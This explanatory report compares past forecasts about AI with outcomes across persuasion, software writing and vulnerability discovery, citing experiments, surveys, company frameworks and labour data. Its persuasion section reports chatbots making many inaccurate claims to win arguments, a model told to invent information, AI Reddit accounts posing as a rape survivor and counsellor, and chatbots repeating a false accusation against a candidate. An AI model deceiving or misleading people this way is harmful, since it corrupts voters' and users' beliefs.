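Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, applied the idea to organized, often secret campaigns to sway a population's opinions. They expected language models to make such campaigns cheaper, open them to more groups and produce more varied text, which is harder to spot than the same message posted repeatedly. The report grew out of an October 2021 workshop and appeared in January 2023. Two of its six authors worked at OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier.

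In October 2023, Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". His warning was about how convincing a machine could be, whereas the earlier ones were largely about cost and volume. None of the warnings included a date or a probability.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Early results were modest. GPT-3's messages raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4 percent, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), and comparisons with human writers gave mixed results.

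In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal information about the participant. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the debates had three turns and participants were not told which kind of opponent they faced. With personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81.7 percent compared with debates between humans, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 26 to 161 percent. If the chance was 50 percent against a human, an 81.7 percent increase in the odds would make it about 65 percent against GPT-4. Without that information, GPT-4's advantage was 21.3 percent and not statistically significant. The study seemed to confirm an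 old fear about microtargeting, the practice of tailoring a political message to one person.

A much larger study found that personal information made little difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion about nine points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point.

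Facts, or claims that looked like facts, worked better. The researchers gave the models eight instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values, and a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the models to supply information beat the basic instruction by 2.3 points, while moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further gain of about 0.3 points.

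The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and ignore whatever limits the large companies set.

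The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was instructed to supply information. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because models that had to produce many claims ran out of accurate ones.

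In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points, perhaps because people there had weaker opinions of the candidates. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

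### Against expert humans

Testing Altman's prediction required comparing AI with skilled people, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had human persuaders and several AI models argue for the same positions on British policy, and offered the humans prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

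| Human persuaders | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

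Altman was therefore right about text conversations. The AI was also better at raising money. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked with the AI gave an average of 21 pence more than people who had a neutral chat, while those who talked with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. But these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and the persuaders were strangers. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than either the AI or a debater.

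### What a few points are worth

An average shift of ten points can come from everyone moving from 35 to 45, or from one person in five moving from 20 to 70 while the others don't move. In the first case nobody crosses the middle of the scale, so the average doesn't show how many people changed sides. A likely Trump voter who moves 3.9 points toward Harris from a low starting point will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

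People switch sides more easily on policy questions, where many start near the middle. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of those who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

Most of the effect also wears off. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising test, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

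Outside a paid study, few people will talk politics with a chatbot for 15 minutes. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political texts voters with AI, said in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that about 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would have long conversations with 5,000 to 20,000 of them. If, for illustration, 4 percent of those changed their vote, the campaign would gain 200 to 800 voters, enough to decide a very close local race but few others.

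Chatbots that people already use every day could have more influence, because people open them without prompting and further conversations could renew the effect each week. The experiments so far tested one or a few conversations, so they can't show how much repeated use would add.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to find out how AI persuades people who haven't signed up for a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted well over 1,000 comments under invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some comments, another AI model first guessed the original poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers didn't disclose that the comments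 were AI-written, as the forum's rules required.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators told the forum's members on April 26, 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. AI would probably be less persuasive elsewhere, since people come to this forum prepared to change their minds.

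Before the study began, the university's ethics committee told the researchers that it would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify the method better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, so in Bazerman and Watkins's terms, the committee recognized the threat but had no authority to mobilize against it. According to the moderators, the team switched to personalized arguments without going back to the committee. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish.

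### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

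A company that used a chatbot to exploit a gambler's addiction through hidden tricks might well break this rule. A campaign whose chatbot gave a voter a large number of mostly accurate claims probably would not. The distinction is reasonable in principle, because a law against convincing arguments would also ban ordinary political campaigning. But it means the EU has prohibited the techniques people feared more, and probably not the method that was most effective in the experiments.

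### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In December 2023, two months after Altman's prediction, OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for severe dangers before release. Persuasion was one of the four risks it covered. OpenAI had promised not to release a model it rated above "medium" risk until it had reduced that risk, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o as medium for persuasion.

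On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what older tools made possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and that many of its problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would handle them by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse.

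Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that detects manipulated media, called it a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed to the danger for children and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about companies dropping risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted some other changes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* but was "definitely not okay with" this one. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended OpenAI, arguing that persuasion is harder to test before release than help with weapons or hacking, and that its harms are less clear-cut.

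The defense is half right. Three months later, Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, showed that researchers can measure persuasiveness quite precisely. But researchers can't yet measure how much damage a given level of persuasiveness would do. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is almost enough on its own to exclude persuasion, because a stolen election might kill nobody and has no obvious price in dollars.

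The risk has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written partly to follow the EU's code of practice for AI developers. It includes "harmful manipulation", with election interference as an example. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and still prefers to watch for misuse after release. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

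### The elections of 2024

The year began with predictions of the first "AI election", according to the Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*. Commentators feared that deepfakes would be so common on social media that voters could no longer tell what was true.

People did use AI to interfere in elections. Besides the New Hampshire robocall, *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) lists Russian attempts to influence the US election and an AI campaign aimed at pro-Ukraine Americans. But AI interference was not as widespread as predicted. The Alan Turing Institute in London found 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections combined. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them.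 They judged that most of the deceptive ones could have been imitated cheaply without AI.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* explains why the warnings were overblown. Persuading large numbers of people and reaching the right ones are both difficult, and microtargeting is less effective than its sellers promise. Social, economic and personal circumstances affect votes much more than AI content does. The experiments on personalization support the same conclusion.

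These studies are good evidence against the prediction about deepfakes. They are less informative about conversations with chatbots, because researchers can count viral videos but can't see private chats, and few campaigns used chatbots to talk with voters in 2024.

### The midterms of 2026

AI was far more common in the next American election. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by May 2026 and 164 by September 4, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026)). By October it had found 220, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One ad showed the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read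 "Celebrate 9/11". The spending total includes ads that used AI without deceiving anyone.

In October, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets (Ahmed (2026), *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Goldstein and colleagues had described something similar. On October 20, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it in a day, and researchers connected it to a Russia-linked group. The next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the accusation to users who asked about it (Council on Foreign Relations, *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*). Most early forecasts had concerned machines that write propaganda, but in this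 case chatbots also spread it, and presenting it as an answer to a question gave it authority.

Even so, the security center that monitored Election Day reported limited threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). In a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information on the election. Campaigns had begun to use chatbots to talk with voters, and Bayar warned that the chatbots might make promises the candidate doesn't endorse (2026, *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*).

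One month is too soon to judge the effect on votes. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* predicted that the most important uses of AI in these midterms might not become known until 2027 or later. It noted that outsiders learned only after 2016 how heavily the Trump campaign had relied on digital advertising.

### Unprepared or rightly unmoved

Congress has passed no law on AI in elections, though some states acted early. Texas and California restricted election deepfakes in 2019. Judging by the 2024 elections, the state laws had little to prevent, and Congress lost little by waiting. Emergency measures against deepfakes in 2023 would have been premature and perhaps aimed at the wrong technique.

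But the forecasts were wrong mainly about reach and attention, and both can change. Chatbots already persuade better than experts when people listen to them, and more people talk with them every year. The sensible policy is therefore to keep measuring and make sure that someone would notice a change, but institutions did worse at this. OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion under its main safety process just before outside researchers showed how strong the capability had become. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026), officials and others say that cooperation on election threats between the federal government, the states and the companies was weakening before the midterms. Neither development has led to a known disaster, but both make it more likely that a real effect would go unnoticed for a while.

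### The four dates

- *First specific public warning*: February 2018, when Brundage and colleagues listed targeted propaganda among the uses of AI. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 came a year later.
- *First working demonstration*: May 2021, in the Georgetown survey of messages by GPT-3. For conversation, it was March 2024, in Salvi's debates.
- *First documented harm*: none of the kind predicted, since nobody has shown that AI persuasion changed an election result. The Zurich experiment deceived Reddit users from November 2024, which is a harm of a different kind.
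- *First binding response in force*: February 2, 2025, when the EU's ban on manipulative AI began to apply.

The warning lead and the response lag cannot be calculated for elections. Counting the Zurich experiment as the first harm would give a lead of 81 months and a lag of three months, but the EU wrote its ban before the experiment began, and Switzerland is not an EU member.

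## AI that writes software

Most AI researchers underestimated how soon AI would write software. In the summer of 2022, a panel of them expected AI to write simple programs in about three to five years, although a product that did so was already on sale. By September 2026, AI wrote over 90 percent of new code at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. People feared that AI would leave fewer jobs for beginning programmers. Economists have found such a decline in American payroll data, but they disagree about how much of it AI caused.

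### From single functions to whole programs

A language model writes code the same way it writes essays. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code. A user wrote a short description of what a function should do, and Codex wrote the function. On 164 small problems, its first answer passed all the tests 28.8 percent of the time. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, had already released a preview of Copilot, an assistant built on Codex, in June 2021.

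Later systems, called coding agents, also run the program, read the error messages and revise the code until it works. Developers also use automatic tests to train models. They have a model attempt a huge number of tasks and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely, without having to pay anyone to grade the answers. In June 2026, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) described a benchmark in which AI rebuilds entire programs without seeing their source code.

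### The forecasts and what happened

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would be able to write short, readable Python code for a simple task such as sorting a list. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reports that the median answer was 2026 and judges that AI managed it in 2021.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the earlier survey between June 12 and August 3, 2022, and received 738 responses. GitHub put Copilot on general sale while the survey was open. Alexander gives the new forecast for simple Python code as 2025, while 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives about 2027. The two may have combined the answers differently. 80,000 Hours also dates the achievement later than Alexander does, to 2023 or 2024, which would make the 2027 forecast three or four years too late.

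*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose forecast for when AI could write simple Python code was 2025. The researchers also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could follow specifications to build a website that handles payments. The MirrorCode results suggest that the website forecast was also too slow, although MirrorCode involves rebuilding an existing program, which is a different task.

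These questions were about what a leading laboratory could do if it tried, so an employer or a student couldn't use the answers to predict when hiring would change. The panel's instincts about jobs were poor. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. The respondents worked in that field and may have thought more about its difficulties than about those of nursing or plumbing.

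The Codex paper was right about the direction of change but gave no date. It expected a limited effect at first, because engineers also confer with colleagues, write specifications and upgrade old systems. It said the effects on software jobs "could be more substantial" as the technology improved, and called for more study. A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) called for tools to forecast the economic effects of future models.

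On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in "three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months later, charitably took him to mean Anthropic's own code and argued that even on that reading the prediction had not come true.

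| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code (2016 survey) | 2026 | 2021, by Alexander's judgment | 5 years too slow |
| Simple Python code (2022 survey) | 2025 or 2027 | 2021 | 4 or 6 years too slow |
| Simple Python code (2023 survey) | 2025 | 2021 | 4 years too slow |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | September 2025 at the latest | Between October 2025 and September 2026, at Anthropic | 1 to 12 months too fast |
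| AI writes essentially all code (Amodei) | March 2026 | Over 90% in September 2026, at Anthropic | Probably 6 months or more too fast |

Amodei's prediction was therefore much closer than the surveys if it was about his own company, but badly wrong in 2025 as a forecast for the whole industry. He had also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that their productivity would rise as long as AI could not do those things. Fortune (2025) reported the prediction as one that "could kill thousands of jobs".

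### How much code AI writes now

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public sale of shares, in which the company stated that Claude now writes 90 percent of Claude's code. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic also stated in the filing that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

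The two figures are hard to reconcile. If AI wrote exactly 90 percent of the code and output had grown exactly 45-fold, engineers would be writing 4.5 times as much code themselves as they had produced by any means in 2024. AI's share would have to be about 98 percent for the human-written amount not to have grown. Either the true share is well above 90 percent or the company measured the two quantities differently.

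A high share of AI-written code also doesn't mean that AI has replaced an equal share of the work. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 900, AI's share is 90 percent, but the engineer has saved no time. Similarly, a 45-fold increase in code isn't necessarily an equal increase in useful software.

Other companies have reported lower shares of AI-written code than Anthropic, but their figures are older. Google put its share at about 25 percent in late 2024 and Microsoft at about 30 percent by mid-2025, according to *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*. Companies count differently, and both figures predate the strongest coding agents, so they don't show how far ahead Anthropic is today.

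METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared models with skilled people on the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that models usually matched or beat the people tested on coding and optimization but did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results fit the way developers train the models, since a computer can check whether a program runs but not whether it is useful.

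### Jobs for young programmers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published in August 2025. They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025, while employment of older developers held steady or grew.

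They then ranked all occupations by exposure to AI. After accounting for changes at each firm, they found that employment of young workers had fallen 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. An update that November raised the figure to 16 percent. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to learn or check their work. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people.

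Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini of Harvard found a similar pattern in résumés and job postings from 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as adopting generative AI if it advertised for people to integrate it. From early 2023, junior employment fell at these firms compared with others, while senior employment kept rising. Most of the decline came from slower hiring, not layoffs. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they hire.

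Other researchers have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked their answers to official records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent on earnings or hours. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported no discernible disruption of the American labor market since ChatGPT's release. They found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods.

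These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Danish data ended in 2024 and mainly covered people who already had jobs, while the Stanford result is about people who are not getting hired. The Yale measure covers the whole labor market. If there were 200,000 young developers in the United States and a fifth of their jobs disappeared, the loss would be 40,000 jobs out of about 160 million, or 0.025 percent, which no measure of the whole labor market would detect.

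In March 2026, Anthropic's economists reported no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those occupations. Anthropic has a stake in the results, although it isn't clear which result would suit the company better.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

Young programmers had other reasons to struggle after 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap. The Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 percent by mid-2023. Job postings for software developers were falling before ChatGPT appeared. Starting in 2022, a tax change also made American companies spread their deductions for software development over five years instead of taking them at once. Congress reversed this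 for domestic work in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to exclude causes such as expensive loans by comparing workers in the same firm and month. This comparison removes the effect of expensive loans if they lead a firm to hire fewer people of every kind. It works less well if the firm cuts only its junior programmers, who cost a lot to train and may leave before they repay the investment. The researchers also found the decline when they left out technology companies.

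The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. The decline began when the tools could complete a function but not a project, and few employers would have stopped hiring graduates because of them. Later data are a better test because interest rates began to fall in September 2024 and the tax rule no longer applies. If the gap keeps widening as agents improve, AI becomes the more likely cause. The rise from 13 to 16 percent supports that explanation but covers too short a period to settle the matter. AI probably accounts for some of the loss, but nobody has shown convincingly how much.

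### Why many people did not believe it

In 2025, a cautious employer or professor had good reason to doubt Amodei's forecasts, because his company sold the product he was praising. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes using AI to improve AI as Anthropic's core business plan, so investors' expectations also depend on such forecasts.

The best independent experiment at the time seemed to contradict him. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent.

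This result gave people a reason to distrust programmers who were enthusiastic about AI tools, as well as the companies selling them. But it came from 16 people using the tools of early 2025 on code they knew better than any assistant could, and it was soon out of date as a general claim about AI.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools and published new estimates in February. Developers from the first study now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less, with a margin from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include no change. METR thought AI had probably made developers faster but that the study had missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Developers who rely on AI have little reason to join a study that may forbid it on half the tasks.

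METR has since tried other methods. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced, but warned that respondents have trouble answering such questions accurately. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) compared people using Claude Opus 4.6 with people using the newer Claude Fable 5. Both groups had eight hours to speed up a program that retrains models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI, but it avoids the problem of developers who won't give AI up.

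Outsiders still can't fully check the most important claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Even well-informed forecasters have kept underestimating AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that her January software forecasts already seemed "much too conservative".

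### Who could have prepared

Computer science teachers had an early and precise warning. In February 2022, James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues published *The Robots Are Coming*, in which they gave Codex the questions from real exams in a first programming course. Its score would have placed it 17th among 71 students. But most departments didn't respond until ChatGPT came out. When Sam Lau and Philip Guo interviewed 20 programming instructors in early 2023, most planned to discourage cheating in the short term, but they disagreed about what to do after that.

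Some courses then changed quickly. In the fall of 2023, the University of California, San Diego taught an introductory course in which students used Copilot from the start and spent more time testing code and breaking problems into parts. Harvard's introductory course gave students an AI tutor that guided them without supplying the answers. New international curriculum guidelines discussed generative AI, but departments decide whether to follow them. A student who chose computer science in 2021 would have graduated in 2025, so even a department that reacted within a year could do little to change the number of programmers entering the market.

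Official statistics were poorly suited to finding the problem. The main American household survey covers about 60,000 households a month, which is too few to track programmers in their early twenties. States collect pay records for nearly every employee, but most don't record occupation. The first strong evidence therefore came from a private payroll company, almost three years after the decline began. In September 2023, the Census Bureau began regularly asking businesses about their use of AI, which helps measure adoption but not lost jobs. *Position* (2026) was still arguing that predicting AI's effect on labor should be a core problem for machine-learning researchers, four years after the hazard analysis called for forecasting tools.

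The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2024 that the number of software developers would grow by about 18 percent by 2033, and a year later it projected about 16 percent by 2034. These projections may prove correct, because cheaper software could increase demand for it. But they cover developers of all ages, so they are little help to a 19-year-old trying to judge the chance of getting a first job.

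Retraining programs were in a worse position because many had been teaching people to code. The main federal program for workers displaced by a specific economic change covered only job losses from foreign trade, and it stopped taking new applicants in July 2022. In August 2025, the Labor Department encouraged states to spend existing training money on AI skills. By then 2U, a large education company, had decided to close its coding boot camps.

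Software companies already guarded against bad code by having a colleague read each change before accepting it, but this gets harder as the volume of code grows. If output rises 45-fold, a reviewer who used to read 200 lines a day would have to read 9,000. In 2024, Google's DORA research group associated a 25 percent increase in AI adoption with a 7.2 percent fall in the stability of software releases. Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, but people can't closely read 45 times as much code, so companies have to rely on automatic tests and AI reviewers.

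Of all these institutions, the statistical agencies had the weakest excuse for waiting, because adding occupations to state pay records would have been useful whether or not AI became able to write software. Departments that rewrote their courses in 2021 would have been betting on one product, and it is still unclear what a retraining program should teach.

### The four dates

- *First specific public warning*: July 2021, in the Codex paper's section on the labor market, though it barely qualifies because it did not say which workers would suffer.
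- *First working demonstration*: June 2021, when GitHub released the preview of Copilot.
- *First documented harm*: late 2022, when employment of young developers began to fall in the ADP records. Researchers published this only in August 2025 and still dispute the cause.
- *First binding response in force*: March 2025, when New York State began requiring employers that report mass layoffs to state whether automation was a reason. This is a state rule on disclosure, and it protects nobody's job.

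If the harm began in November 2022, the warning came 16 months earlier and the response 28 months later. New York's rule also provides little information about the loss that the payroll studies found, because it requires companies to report layoffs, not decisions to stop hiring graduates.

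## AI that finds flaws in software

A model that can write a program can also find mistakes in one. Some mistakes are vulnerabilities, which let someone do things the software's owner did not permit, such as reading other customers' records. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Researchers had warned in 2018 about automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and in 2025 a British agency had estimated how likely the danger was. But the people who check, catalogue and repair software were already behind when the model appeared. By mid-November, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 was more than double the total for 2025.

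### From discovery to installation

Finding a flaw makes nobody safer until the affected computers are running a fix. Reaching that point usually takes five more steps, though the order can vary.

1. *Verification*: Someone reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks that nobody has already fixed it.
2. *Report*: The finder privately tells the people who maintain the software. By a convention that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
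3. *Patch*: The maintainers write, test and release an update that repairs the flaw.
4. *CVE entry*: The flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database then add a severity score and a list of affected products.
5. *Installation*: Every organization that uses the software works out whether it is affected, tests the patch on its own systems and installs it.

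If AI speeds up finding flaws but not fixing them, reports pile up. Suppose the volunteers on a project can fix ten flaws a week and receive eight reports. If AI raises the number of reports to 80 a week, the volunteers still fix ten, and the backlog grows by 70 a week. Attackers can use similar AI to find the same flaws before the volunteers fix them.

A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI for this work more than for finding unknown flaws, or "zero-days". In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven.

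Most organizations install patches far more slowly than that. In 2025 they completely fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix was 43 days, according to Verizon figures cited by CyberScoop (2026).

Finding flaws, fixing them and delivering the fixes can be fast when one organization controls most of the process. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and Firefox normally updates itself. Companies that used another Anthropic model on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had fixed far fewer of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

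### Two British assessments

The 2018 report on malicious use described a scenario in which criminals use machine learning to find flaws and spread ransomware, but gave no probability for it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the government and the public on computer security, later made more usable forecasts.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. The NCSC thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and that finding and exploiting flaws would still need human experts. It assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI", but advised readers to keep that assumption under review because a breakthrough could change the outlook for zero-days. It also said that attackers were already exploiting flaws sooner after a patch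 came out, and that AI was highly likely to make this problem worse.

The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on May 7, 2025. It said the most important development would "highly likely" be AI that helps people find and exploit flaws. "Highly likely" belongs to a standard scale used in British intelligence assessments, which gives each phrase a range of probabilities.

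| Judgement for the period to 2027 | NCSC's grade | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI helps skilled attackers discover and exploit zero-days | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defenses lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
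| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for defense | Remote chance | 5% or less |

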